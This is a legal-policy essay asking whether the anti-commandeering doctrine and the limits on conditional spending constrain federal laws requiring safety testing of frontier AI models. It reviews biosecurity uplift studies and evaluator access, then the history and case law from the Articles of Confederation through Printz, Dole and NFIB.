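# Anti-Commandeering Doctrine and the Power to Require Safety Testing of AI Developers

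## The question and the ways a government can get an AI model tested

The anti-commandeering doctrine is a rule of United States constitutional law that bars Congress from ordering a state to make, keep or enforce a law, or drafting state officials into carrying out a federal programme. The Supreme Court developed the rule in disputes between the federal government and the states. Whether it is also a good model for limiting what the federal government may demand of private companies is a separate question. That question now has practical importance because members of Congress have introduced bills to compel safety testing of the most powerful AI models.

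Suppose Congress wants every new frontier model tested, before its release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Statutes often define these models by the amount of computation used in training, commonly more than 10^26 operations. Congress could get the models tested in four ways.

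The simplest way for a government to get an AI model tested is to order the developer to cooperate. A federal statute would require the company to run the test or let someone else run it, and would fine it for refusing. Congress might instead order the states to do the testing, for example by requiring each state's health department to test the models of any developer with an office there. The anti-commandeering doctrine prohibits ordering states in this way.

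Congress could also use conditional spending, which offers money on terms that the recipient may accept or refuse. A state might get a grant for setting up a testing laboratory, and a developer might win a federal contract only if it lets testers examine its models. Or Congress could write one federal testing rule and preempt, or displace, the states' rules. It can also preempt state rules without replacing them, and when it does so for a fixed period the result is a moratorium. A developer who wants to avoid regulation and a citizen who wants models tested can therefore both favour "one national rule".

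### What a safety evaluation involves

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely. For biological weapons, researchers usually try to measure "uplift", or how much better people do with the model's help than without it. They have measured it in several ways, with different results.

One way to test a model is to have novices use it for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave some novices access to language models and others only the internet, then gave both groups eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of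 them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did.

However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, found that access to the models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks that imitate parts of the procedure for rebuilding a virus, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, notes modest gains in intermediate progress. The trial's models are now well over a year old. The same review cites work in which newer frontier models gave accurate step-by-step guidance for producing live poliovirus using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier.

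Developers run their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The scoring rubric listed 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. The trial involved no laboratory work and covered only one pathogen, and Reflection treated the result as one piece of evidence among others.

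Someone then has to decide what result counts as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including that the uplift must appear in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties and that the model's instructions must lead to success with a given frequency across users. A statute that requires only "testing for biological risk" sets no such criteria. It also doesn't specify the kind of test, and the choice between a computer exercise and a laboratory trial could easily decide whether a model passes.

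The developer can run the evaluation itself, as Reflection did, or let an outside body do it. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, and the UK AI Security Institute does it for the UK government. Some proposals would add independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

Outside evaluators need access to the model, information about it and enough time to work before they can reach useful conclusions, and they depend on the company for all three. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these needs separately. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send prompts to the model and read its responses. Even then, the evaluator may want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests,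 since refusals can hide what the model can do. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator retrain the model on custom data. "White-box" access lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal states.

Evaluators with deeper access to a model find dangerous abilities that they would miss by only questioning it. Deeper access also makes trade secrets easier to leak. In the worst case, an evaluator might reconstruct some of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that competitors would most want. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for instance by having evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

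Time is often the scarcest resource for evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

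A test of the model may also miss risks elsewhere in the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for audits of the whole company, in which independent experts check its safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the model's internals. They argue for this broader scope because harm can come from a model the company uses only in-house, or from weak security around a model that passed every test. Such an audit looks more like a bank examination than a set of questions put to a chatbot. It demands much more of the company, which might well fight it even if it would not object to the questions.

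### Testing, reporting and permission to release

The word "testing" covers duties that burden a developer to very different degrees. Under a law that required testing alone, the company would only have to run the bioweapon trial. It could find that its model gives novices a great deal of help, file the results and launch the next morning without breaking that particular law.

Congress could add a duty of disclosure, requiring the company to send the results to an agency or publish them. Disclosure lets other people react, but only if they understand what is disclosed. Brundage and colleagues do not think transparency can replace outside scrutiny, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

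The strictest option is to require approval. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a system in which a developer must demonstrate safety before a regulator lets it proceed. They compare it with the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. For AI, the regulator could require approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights, or gives customers access over the internet.

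These differences matter legally because the company can object to each duty on different grounds, and an argument that defeats one may not defeat the others. A test takes staff time and exposes secrets. A duty to publish raises the problem of compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to require expression. An approval rule can keep a finished product off the market while a rival's is already on sale.

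### Two governments and a list of powers

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, called its enumerated powers, while the states keep a general power to govern. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins and colleagues, 2023), a report by Congress's research service, quotes James Madison's description of the federal powers as "few and defined" and those of the states as "numerous and indefinite". A state legislature can therefore require AI testing without pointing to a grant of power in the federal Constitution, but Congress needs such a grant.

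The obvious candidate is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Courts read it to cover three things:

- the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and airspace;
- the vehicles, people and goods that move through them;
- activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

For economic activity of the last kind, Congress needs only a rational basis for thinking that the activity, added up across the country, has such an effect. Selling a model to customers in fifty states easily meets that test. Hickey and colleagues recount that a majority of the Justices agreed in 2012 that the Commerce Clause does not reach inactivity, such as a person's failure to buy insurance. A developer that has trained a model and is preparing to sell it would have trouble arguing that it is inactive.

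When Congress acts within its powers, the Supremacy Clause makes its law prevail over conflicting state law, which is the basis for preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, Congress may displace state regulation of an activity in whole or in part. Displacing a state's law can be hard to distinguish from commanding the state, and the distinction is now debated for AI. A writer on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that neither full preemption of state AI laws nor a temporary moratorium would commandeer the states, but thinks broad preemption without a federal standard is a bad idea.

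The Tenth Amendment reserves "to the States respectively, or to the people" the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment*, part of an official commentary, describes two ways the Supreme Court has read this text. The Court has sometimes called it a truism that adds nothing to the list of powers. At other times the Court has found in the amendment, or in the federal structure it confirms, limits that bind Congress even on subjects Congress may regulate. The anti-commandeering doctrine is one such limit. A federal testing law therefore needs the support of a listed power, and nothing else in the Constitution may forbid it.

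The Constitution Annotated notes that the Tenth Amendment's protections apply when Congress regulates "States as States", and not when it regulates private individuals or businesses. A company that resists a federal order would therefore ordinarily rely on its own rights, chiefly free speech under the First Amendment, freedom from unreasonable searches under the Fourth and the protection of property under the Fifth. Courts also decide the two kinds of claim differently. Judges do not weigh burdens against benefits in a commandeering case, so if Congress orders a state laboratory to test a model, the order fails even if the test is useful and takes little work. When private rights are at stake, judges usually do some weighing, and ask how much the government demands, for what reason and with what safeguards.

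The division is not strict. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that a criminal defendant may challenge the federal statute she is charged under for invading powers reserved to the states. Blackman (2011), in *The Relationship Between Federalism and Individual Liberty in Bond v. United States*, quotes the Court's explanation that her rights "do not belong to a State." A developer could presumably likewise challenge a law that required state officials to test its models. But its complaint would be that Congress had exceeded its powers over the states, which would not make the developer immune from orders addressed to itself.

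### Why anyone would borrow the states' rule

The anti-commandeering argument appeals partly because "commandeer" has a broader meaning in everyday English than in constitutional law. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) explained that Congress had created the act so that presidents could "commandeer" means of production in wartime. That is the everyday sense of the word, but a reader who learns that the Constitution forbids commandeering may suppose that it gave Anthropic a defence.

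A more serious argument starts from the last words of the Tenth Amendment, "or to the people". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has stated its premises, which are that Washington may not commandeer the states to carry out federal programmes and that the amendment treats states and people equivalently. The argument concludes that Washington may not commandeer people either. Barnett (2010), in *Commandeering the People*, made the case at length against the federal requirement that individuals buy health insurance, and called such economic mandates "directly analogous" to orders that conscript states. The argument gets some support from the Supreme Court's statement that the Constitution protects state sovereignty "for the protection of individuals". If individuals are the ones who ultimately benefit, protecting them directly can look like a small extension.

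A testing order also somewhat resembles conscription. The company must devote its engineers, its computers and perhaps several weeks of its release schedule to a purpose the government has chosen, much as a drafted state official would have to devote working hours.

The law professor Orin Kerr found the argument unpersuasive when Barnett made it. In *A Response to Randy on "No Commandeering"* (2012), he objected that existing doctrine concerns the commandeering of states, and that a ban on commandeering people would be a new principle presented as an old one and would be hard to limit. He asked whether the tax deduction for mortgages commandeers people into buying houses if a modest financial penalty for going without insurance counts as commandeering, and how the principle would apply to the military draft. He thought it arbitrary to confine the principle to economic orders, since an order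 to risk death in combat is far more intrusive than an order to spend a few hundred dollars.

AI developers are in a weaker position than the individuals Barnett was defending against a duty to contract with private companies. A testing law would apply to firms that have already chosen to build and sell the product, and regulators have long told such firms how to do so.

Whether the analogy holds depends on why the Supreme Court barred the federal government from commandeering states. If its reasons concern what happens to anyone the federal government conscripts, they may also apply to a company told to test its model. If they concern the special place of state governments, and rest on the assumption that Congress can always regulate private parties directly instead, then the doctrine does not protect developers, and any limit on compelled testing has to come from other law.

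## 1781 to 1997: how the Court came to forbid orders to states

The Supreme Court traces its rule to the failure of a national government that could give orders only to states. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which took effect in 1781, Congress could not tax people or pass laws that bound them. It sent each state a "requisition", a demand for its share of the money, soldiers or supplies the union needed, and depended on the state to raise it. During the war with Britain, some states did not send the troops they had promised, and Congress could not punish them, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation*.

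In February 1780 Congress demanded food from the states, and they failed to supply it. In its account of that failure, *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) quotes George Washington's complaint that one state would comply with a requisition, another would neglect it and a third "executes it by halves". To get what it needed, Congress could either bypass the states and tax people directly or find a way to force the states to obey.

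The states still failed to pay after the war. In 1785 Congress asked them for $3 million, four times the previous year's request (Macmillan, *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*). Cain and Dougherty (1999) found in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that states often failed to pay although they had the money. Each state gained by leaving the bill to the others. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that some states had paid nothing since the war, and that others had paid at first but stopped once they saw that they were carrying the whole burden (quoted in Dougherty 2009, *The History of State Compliance*).

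The Constitutional Convention of 1787 considered two main plans. William Paterson's New Jersey Plan would have kept Congress working through the states, while Edmund Randolph's Virginia Plan let Congress pass laws that bound people directly. Randolph warned that Paterson's plan would require Congress to coerce states, which he called "impracticable, expensive, cruel to individuals". The Convention chose the Virginia Plan.

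Alexander Hamilton defended that choice in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote to win support for the new Constitution. In Federalist 15 he argued that the "great and radical vice" of the Confederation was that it legislated for states rather than for the individuals in them. In Federalist 16 he added that the national government must "stand in need of no intermediate legislations". He told New York's ratifying convention that no state would let Congress use it to coerce another, so Congress would need a standing army to collect what the states owed or have to go without the money. He argued that this problem would disappear if federal laws applied to individuals, as state laws did.

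Two centuries later, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor built much of her opinion in the leading commandeering case, *New York v. United States* (1992, online at Justia), on these speeches and essays. They are strong evidence that the framers gave Congress power over individuals, but weaker evidence that they also took away its power over states. One early draft of the New Jersey Plan would have had state judges and officials carry out federal laws, but O'Connor found no sign that the delegates debated it.

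### Unsettled law before 1992

The Court did not face an order of this kind until the 1970s, when the Environmental Protection Agency told states to run emissions tests on cars and to set aside lanes for buses and carpools. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the regulations. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the government had stopped defending the regulations, and the Justices did not rule on them.

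In *Hodel* (1981), the Court upheld a federal law on strip mining because a state that disliked the federal standards could leave the regulation to the federal government. It remarked, however, that Congress may not "commandeer" state legislatures by compelling them to enact and enforce a federal programme. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), it upheld a law that made state utility commissions consider federal energy standards. A state could avoid this requirement by ceasing to regulate utilities, but no state was likely to do so. Justice O'Connor dissented in part.

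The Court also changed its mind twice about whether ordinary federal wage laws bind states as employers. It said yes in 1968, no in 1976 and yes again in *Garcia* (1985), which concerned a public transit authority in San Antonio. The majority in *Garcia* thought states should look mainly to politics for protection, since the voters of each state choose the members of Congress. The Constitution Annotated reads the decision as implying that the Tenth Amendment gave states no protection that a court could enforce. A lawyer in 1990 could therefore cite a remark in *Hodel* that favoured the states, but also a more recent decision that left them to seek protection mainly through Congress.

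### The radioactive waste case

Hospitals, laboratories, factories and nuclear power plants produce low-level radioactive waste, some of which must stay isolated for hundreds of years. By 1979 only Nevada, Washington and South Carolina had sites that accepted it. Nevada and Washington shut theirs temporarily that year, and South Carolina's governor, who did not want the whole country's waste, halved the amount his state would take.

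Congress responded in 1980 by making each state responsible for the waste generated within its borders. States could form regional groups called compacts, which could refuse waste from outside starting in 1986. The law had no penalty for a state that did nothing. By 1985 the only compacts with working sites were those built around the original three states. Another 31 states risked having nowhere to send their waste.

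The states then negotiated a compromise, largely through the National Governors' Association, and Congress wrote it into a new law. The three states with sites would keep accepting waste until the end of 1992, and the others would stop depending on them. The law gave the other states three incentives to comply.

- **Money.** The three states could add a surcharge to waste from outside their regions, rising from $10 to $40 per cubic foot. A quarter of the proceeds went into a federal account, which paid states that met a series of deadlines.
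- **Access.** A state that missed deadlines could face surcharges of two to four times the normal rate, and could then lose the use of the sites altogether.
- **Taking title.** A state that still could not dispose of its waste in 1996 would have to take ownership of it whenever the company that produced it asked. If the state was slow to collect the waste, it would owe the company damages.

New York chose to build its own site and identified five possible locations in two counties, where residents objected. In 1990 the state and both counties sued the federal government.

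All nine Justices upheld the money and access incentives. Congress may permit states to burden interstate commerce, so it could let them impose the surcharge, and it may tax the proceeds. It may also attach conditions to the money it pays out, within limits the Court set in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The access incentive offered the same kind of choice as the mining law in *Hodel*. If New York did nothing, the burden would fall on the hospitals and power plants that could no longer ship their waste, and the state government would not have to spend money or pass a law.

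Six Justices struck down the take-title rule. O'Connor wrote that Congress could not hand private companies' waste to a state, because this would amount to forcing the state to subsidise those companies. Nor could Congress order a state to regulate waste. The law let New York choose between the two, but she wrote that a choice between "two unconstitutionally coercive regulatory techniques" was no choice. The government pointed out that states had wide freedom in how they disposed of the waste. O'Connor replied that they still lacked the crucial option of declining.

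The government also argued that a serious enough national problem should justify an order to the states. O'Connor rejected this argument, writing that however strong the federal interest, Congress must legislate directly and "may not conscript state governments as its agents".

New York's case was weakened most by its own officials' support for the law. A deputy commissioner of the state's energy office had testified for it, one of the state's senators had spoken for it, and the state had gone on exporting waste under the deal. O'Connor answered that the Constitution divides power to protect individuals, so state officials cannot waive that division, just as a President's signature cannot validate a law that invades his own powers. She added that officials may have selfish reasons to consent. Nearly everyone agrees that the country needs waste sites, but hardly anyone wants one nearby, so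 federal politicians would rather make the states choose the location, and state politicians prefer to say that Washington left them no alternative.

In this passage, O'Connor was explaining why state officials cannot waive the rule. Her phrase "for the protection of individuals" lends some support to the case for extending the doctrine to private parties, but she did not suggest that individuals were exempt from federal orders.

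Elsewhere in the opinion, O'Connor wrote that the framers chose a Constitution giving Congress "the power to regulate individuals, not States". Congress does not need the power to command states because it can command the people and companies within them, and New York did not dispute that Congress could have regulated the producers of the waste directly. On the same reasoning, Congress may order an AI developer to test its own model. O'Connor also indicated that private parties should look for protection in limits such as the First Amendment, which restricts how Congress may use its Commerce Clause power to regulate publishers.

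Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens. He argued that Congress had acted as a referee among states that had asked it to ratify their agreement, and that New York was trying to escape its obligations after collecting the benefits. He called the *Hodel* remark "classic dicta", meaning that the Court had not needed it to decide that case and so was not bound by it. He also complained that O'Connor had quoted only half of a sentence from *FERC*, omitting the half that acknowledged that the Court had sometimes upheld laws that in effect directed state decision-makers.

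White thought the ruling would do little to stop a determined Congress, which could pay states to take title to the waste or forbid anyone to ship waste out of a state that had not made arrangements for it. He found it ironic that a decision in the name of federalism gave Congress less reason to let states work out their own solutions. His criticism of the 1992 result is fair, but it also confirms how narrow the rule is. A ban on shipments would have seriously harmed New York's hospitals and power plants, and nobody on the Court doubted that Congress could impose one.

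### The sheriffs' case

Five years later the Court considered whether Congress could give orders to individual state and local officials. The Brady Act of 1993 required the Attorney General to set up a national system for instant background checks on gun buyers by November 1998. Until then a dealer had to collect a sworn form from anyone buying a handgun, check the buyer's identity, send a copy of the form to the chief local law enforcement officer and normally wait five business days. The officer had to make a "reasonable effort" in that time to find out whether the purchase would be legal. Sheriffs Jay Printz of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack of Graham County, Arizona, sued.

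In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that the sheriffs did not have to run the checks. He conceded that no text in the Constitution addresses the precise question, and argued from history, structure and precedent. The Justices took almost seven months to decide the case, according to the Federalist Society's *Printz v. United States*, and Stevens read parts of his dissent aloud.

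Scalia's historical argument was mainly that early Congresses had passed almost no laws giving orders to state executive officials. The exception required governors to hand over fugitives from other states, a duty the Constitution itself imposes. Congress had also given duties to state courts, such as recording applications for citizenship, but the Constitution expressly binds state judges to federal law. In 1789, when the new government needed jails, Congress only recommended that states hold federal prisoners in theirs, and offered 50 cents a month for each prisoner. When Georgia refused, Congress authorised federal marshals to rent temporary jails. Even in 1917, when a statute arguably let President Wilson command state officers to help run the military draft, he asked governors for help instead. Scalia thought this record tended to show that Congress lacked the power to command state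 executives, but he did not call it conclusive.

Scalia then turned to the structure of the Constitution, which he described as a system of "dual sovereignty" in which state and federal governments each answer separately to the people. He argued that federal power would grow enormously if Congress could use the police of all 50 states without paying for them. He added that the Constitution makes the President responsible for carrying out federal law, but the Brady Act gave part of that job to thousands of local officers whom the President could neither appoint nor remove.

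Scalia considered precedent the most conclusive argument. The government argued that the waste case was different because the sheriffs were not making policy, only carrying out a small, well-defined task. Scalia doubted this, since someone has to decide how many hours a "reasonable effort" takes and which investigations must wait. He also thought that removing all discretion would make matters worse, because it would turn states into "puppets of a ventriloquist Congress". Stevens argued that the Act gave orders to individual officers, not to the state. Scalia answered that this distinction didn't matter because the Act controlled the officers in their official capacity.

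The government's last argument was that the checks were useful, temporary and not much work. Scalia answered that no balancing of interests can save a law whose whole purpose is to direct a state's executive branch.

The majority left open whether Congress may require state and local authorities to report information, as several federal laws do, for example about missing children. Scalia said that laws requiring only information "do not involve the precise issue" in the case, and O'Connor repeated the point in a separate opinion. The distinction could matter for AI if Congress told a state agency only to forward reports it already held about AI models.

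In *Printz*, Stevens also observed that Congress could require private people, such as hospital executives or school administrators, to give gun dealers relevant information about a buyer. Scalia called this "undoubtedly true". He also agreed that the burden on the police would be permissible if Congress similarly burdened private parties with access to the same kind of data, though he thought this impossible here because the officers were searching records that only officials could see. The majority did not rule on the Act's duties for gun dealers, since no dealer had sued. It treated the question as one of severability, whether Congress would have wanted those duties to survive without the sheriffs' part of the scheme.

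Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, doubted that Congress could regulate these gun sales at all, because a sale within one state might lie outside the Commerce Clause and the Second Amendment might protect the buyer. Neither objection concerns commandeering, so a gun dealer could have raised both even if the law had required nothing of sheriffs.

### Liberty, blame and cost

In the two cases, the majority gave three practical reasons for the rule. The first was that it protects liberty. Madison wrote in Federalist 51 that dividing power between two governments, and then among the branches of each, gives the people a "double security" because each government can check the other. A state is less able to resist the federal government if its police take federal orders.

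Stevens thought the rule would have the opposite effect. If Congress cannot use local officers, it must hire its own, and he doubted that a large national police force was safer for liberty than requiring a few hours of work from sheriffs. He also asked what would happen in an emergency, such as an epidemic that called for the mass inoculation of children before federal staff could arrive. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that in Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, the member governments carry out many of the central body's laws, partly because people there believe this protects local independence. Scalia answered that foreign experience is useful for writing a constitution but not for interpreting one, and that the framers had studied such systems and disliked them. That may be a good reason for a court to disregard Breyer's examples, but they are still evidence that a free federation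 can work without the American rule.

The majority's second reason is accountability. O'Connor wrote that when Congress makes a state carry out a federal programme, state officials may be blamed instead of the federal officials who designed it. Voters know whom to hold responsible when Congress overrides state law itself. Scalia gave the example of a gun buyer wrongly listed as a felon in a federal database, who would probably blame the sheriff. Justia's commentary on the waste case treats accountability as the main point of the decision.

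Stevens replied that voters are not so easily confused, and that local officials tell them where an unpopular duty comes from. Printz and Mack, the two sheriffs who sued, had both denounced the Brady Act in public, and Mack had written a book about his views, but sheriffs who go to court are hardly typical. Stevens complained that the majority had no empirical evidence that voters blame the wrong officials, but he offered little evidence that they don't.

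The argument about blame also applies to an arrangement the Court allows. A state that accepts federal money to run a federal programme can take the blame for that programme too. The Court answers that residents can still make their state refuse, so the argument then depends less on whether voters understand the arrangement than on whether the state had a choice.

The third reason is cost. If Congress can make states pay for its programmes, its members can take credit for solving a problem without raising federal taxes. Stevens answered that Congress had already dealt with this through the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which lets any member object to a bill that would impose large unfunded costs on states and then requires an explicit vote before the bill can proceed. In the law's first year, budget officials identified five bills whose costs exceeded its threshold. One failed, Congress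 softened three, and the fifth raised the minimum wage for both public and private employers.

Justice David Souter would have dealt with the problem of cost by making the federal government pay. He had joined O'Connor's opinion in 1992 and still thought that Congress could not order a legislature to pass a law, because deciding whether to pass laws is a legislature's job. But he saw no objection to ordering an executive officer to carry out a federal law, since carrying out laws is what such officers do. He thought the founding-era sources might require fair payment for that work, and would have sent the case back to consider the sheriffs' complaint that they had no budget for the checks. Payment would have met a concern about cost, but the majority forbade the order whether or not Congress paid. This suggests that the concern supports the rule but does not fully explain it.

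O'Connor wrote that the Court's task would be the same "even if one could prove that federalism secured no ...". She was applying a division of power that she found in the Constitution, and the practical reasons came afterwards. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use those reasons to protect companies, because the Court did not treat them as sufficient, or even necessary, for protecting states.

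### What the founders thought

Because much depends on what the Constitution's structure implies, the Justices argued at length about history. Stevens accepted that the framers had given Congress power over individuals because requisitions had failed. But he argued that this added to the power to command states, which Congress had under the Articles and which nothing in the new Constitution ended. Scalia replied, drawing on the law professor Saikrishna Prakash, that the framers copied many of Congress's powers almost word for word from the Articles, so when they wanted to keep an old power they wrote it down.

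Souter said that *The Federalist* decided the case for him. In Federalist 27, Hamilton wrote that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would be "incorporated into the operations of the national government" and made "auxiliary to the enforcement of its laws". Souter took this to mean that Congress could require state officers to help. Scalia objected that Hamilton derived this result from the officers' oath to support the Constitution. On Souter's reading, the oath would require officers to enforce federal laws even when Congress had not asked them to, which nobody believed. Scalia added that Hamilton's list began with legislatures, which the Court had already held that Congress could not command. He concluded that Hamilton meant only that state officials must not obstruct federal law. Souter answered that nobody would call a person an "auxiliary" merely for staying out of the way.

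They also disagreed about taxes. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, had warned of a "swarm" of federal revenue officers. Hamilton and Madison reassured them that Congress would probably use state officers to collect its taxes. Stevens read this as a claim that Congress could command those officers. Scalia thought Hamilton and Madison had assumed the states would agree, and noted that Hamilton had spoken of paying the officers.

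*Commandeering and Constitutional Change* (Campbell 2013) reinterprets this exchange. It argues that defenders of the states wanted local officers to enforce federal law, since they trusted their own officials more than strangers sent from the capital, and that the Federalists, who supported a stronger union, "first planted the seeds" of the rule against commandeering. This reverses the usual assumption that a power to command state officers would have pleased supporters of a strong national government and alarmed their opponents. In the 1780s Hamilton and others had insisted on federal collectors for a proposed import duty, and the dispute helped defeat the duty. On this account, Hamilton was making a concession when he later promised that Congress would use state officers. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, praises the article for making sense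 of the confusing evidence.

Campbell's findings weaken Scalia's argument about what the ratifiers believed, because they point to a strong consensus that commandeering was constitutional. They give some support to his argument about later practice, because early Congresses did generally avoid using state officers. That habit, together with changing political priorities, soon eroded the consensus. On this account, the rule would rest on a custom that grew up after ratification, which is a respectable basis for constitutional law but not the one O'Connor and Scalia emphasised. The Court has shown no sign of reconsidering. In 2018, five years after Campbell's article, it relied on the doctrine again in *Murphy v. NCAA* to strike down a federal law that kept states from legalising sports betting.

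## 1987 to 2013: conditions attached to federal money

In the radioactive waste case, all nine Justices let Congress pay states for meeting deadlines it could not have ordered them to meet. A state can refuse such an offer, unlike an order. If it does, it loses the money but keeps control of its laws and its officials' time.

Congress can also pay for things it has no power to regulate. The Constitution lets it spend for the "general Welfare". Madison thought this covered only subjects that other clauses let Congress regulate, such as interstate commerce, while Hamilton thought the spending power was not limited to those subjects. The Supreme Court sided with Hamilton in 1936, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026).

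These conditions can be broad, but they bind only those who accept them. The Supreme Court most recently applied this rule in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). Damon Landor, a Rastafarian prisoner who leaves his hair uncut for religious reasons, said that prison officers threw away a court ruling he had shown them and shaved his head. Louisiana's prison system had accepted federal money under a law whose terms protect prisoners' religious practice. The Court held 6–3 that Landor could not sue the officers personally under that law because they had made no agreement with the federal government.

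Justice Neil Gorsuch compared such laws to contracts. A court will not enforce a contract signed under duress, and it reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Likewise, Congress may not force its money on a state and must state its conditions plainly. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought requiring personal consent was an empty formality, since Congress could have asked the officers to consent or asked the state to pass a law.

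### Drinking ages and highway money

In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold some highway money from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer of up to 3.2% alcohol and stood to lose 5% of its funds under certain highway programmes. It sued, relying mainly on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and left states broad control over liquor. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age itself.

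Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion set out the test that courts still use. The spending must serve the general welfare, though he thought judges should largely defer to Congress on whether it does. Congress had found that different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across state lines to drink, and that finding was enough to meet this requirement.

The condition must also be clear, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. Rehnquist took this rule from a 1981 case about grants for people with developmental disabilities. The findings section of the grant law declared that these people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that this declaration did not bind the states, because Congress had not said unambiguously that it was a condition of the money. The drinking-age law was clear because it named an age and a penalty.

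Rehnquist added that a condition might be invalid if it was unrelated to the federal interest in the programme. He found drinking ages directly related to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway money. Justice O'Connor, who would write the opinion in the waste case five years later, dissented. She accepted that Congress could insist on safe highways when it paid for them, but thought the sale of alcohol too remote from building roads. The Court has never struck down a funding condition for being unrelated to the programme. According to a commentary from the National Constitution Center, this requirement has had little effect because one can usually describe the purpose of a grant broadly enough to cover the condition.

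A condition is also invalid if another part of the Constitution forbids it. South Dakota argued that the Twenty-first Amendment forbade this one, because Congress was getting indirectly what it might not be able to order. Rehnquist read the requirement more narrowly. Congress may not pay a state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel and unusual punishment, but a state that raises its drinking age violates nobody's rights. On this reading, conditional spending is useful to Congress because it can pay for results it has no power to command.

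Finally, Rehnquist accepted that an offer might be so large that "pressure turns into compulsion". South Dakota argued that the law was coercive because so many states had complied. He answered that an offer is not unconstitutional just because it succeeds, and called the loss of 5% of some highway funds "relatively mild encouragement". He did not suggest what percentage would have been too much, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* notes.

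### The Medicaid expansion

The Court first found that an offer of federal money went too far 25 years later, in a case about Medicaid. Medicaid is a joint programme in which the federal government helps states pay for medical care for poor families, disabled people and other groups. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required state programmes to cover adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level by 2014. The Supreme Court (2012) explained that many states did not cover childless adults at all. A state that refused to expand its programme could lose the federal money it already received for existing patients as well as the new money.

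In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Justices found this threat unconstitutional in two separate opinions. Several appeals courts treat the narrower one, which Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for himself and two others, as the binding precedent.

Roberts relied partly on the amount at stake. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10% of most states' total revenue, and a state that lost it would have had to drop patients or find the money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) quotes him calling the threat a "gun to the head" and "economic dragooning".

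He also objected that Congress was threatening to withdraw money on which states already depended in order to make them join a new health programme. He did not regard the expansion as an adjustment to Medicaid, and thought that states could not have foreseen it when they joined. The Court let Congress go on offering money for the expansion, but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid funds from states that declined.

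| | *Dole* (1987) | *NFIB* (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What a refusing state could lose | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's budget | Less than 0.5% | More than 10% |
| What Congress wanted | A drinking age of 21 | A large expansion of Medicaid |
| Result | Upheld | Unconstitutional |

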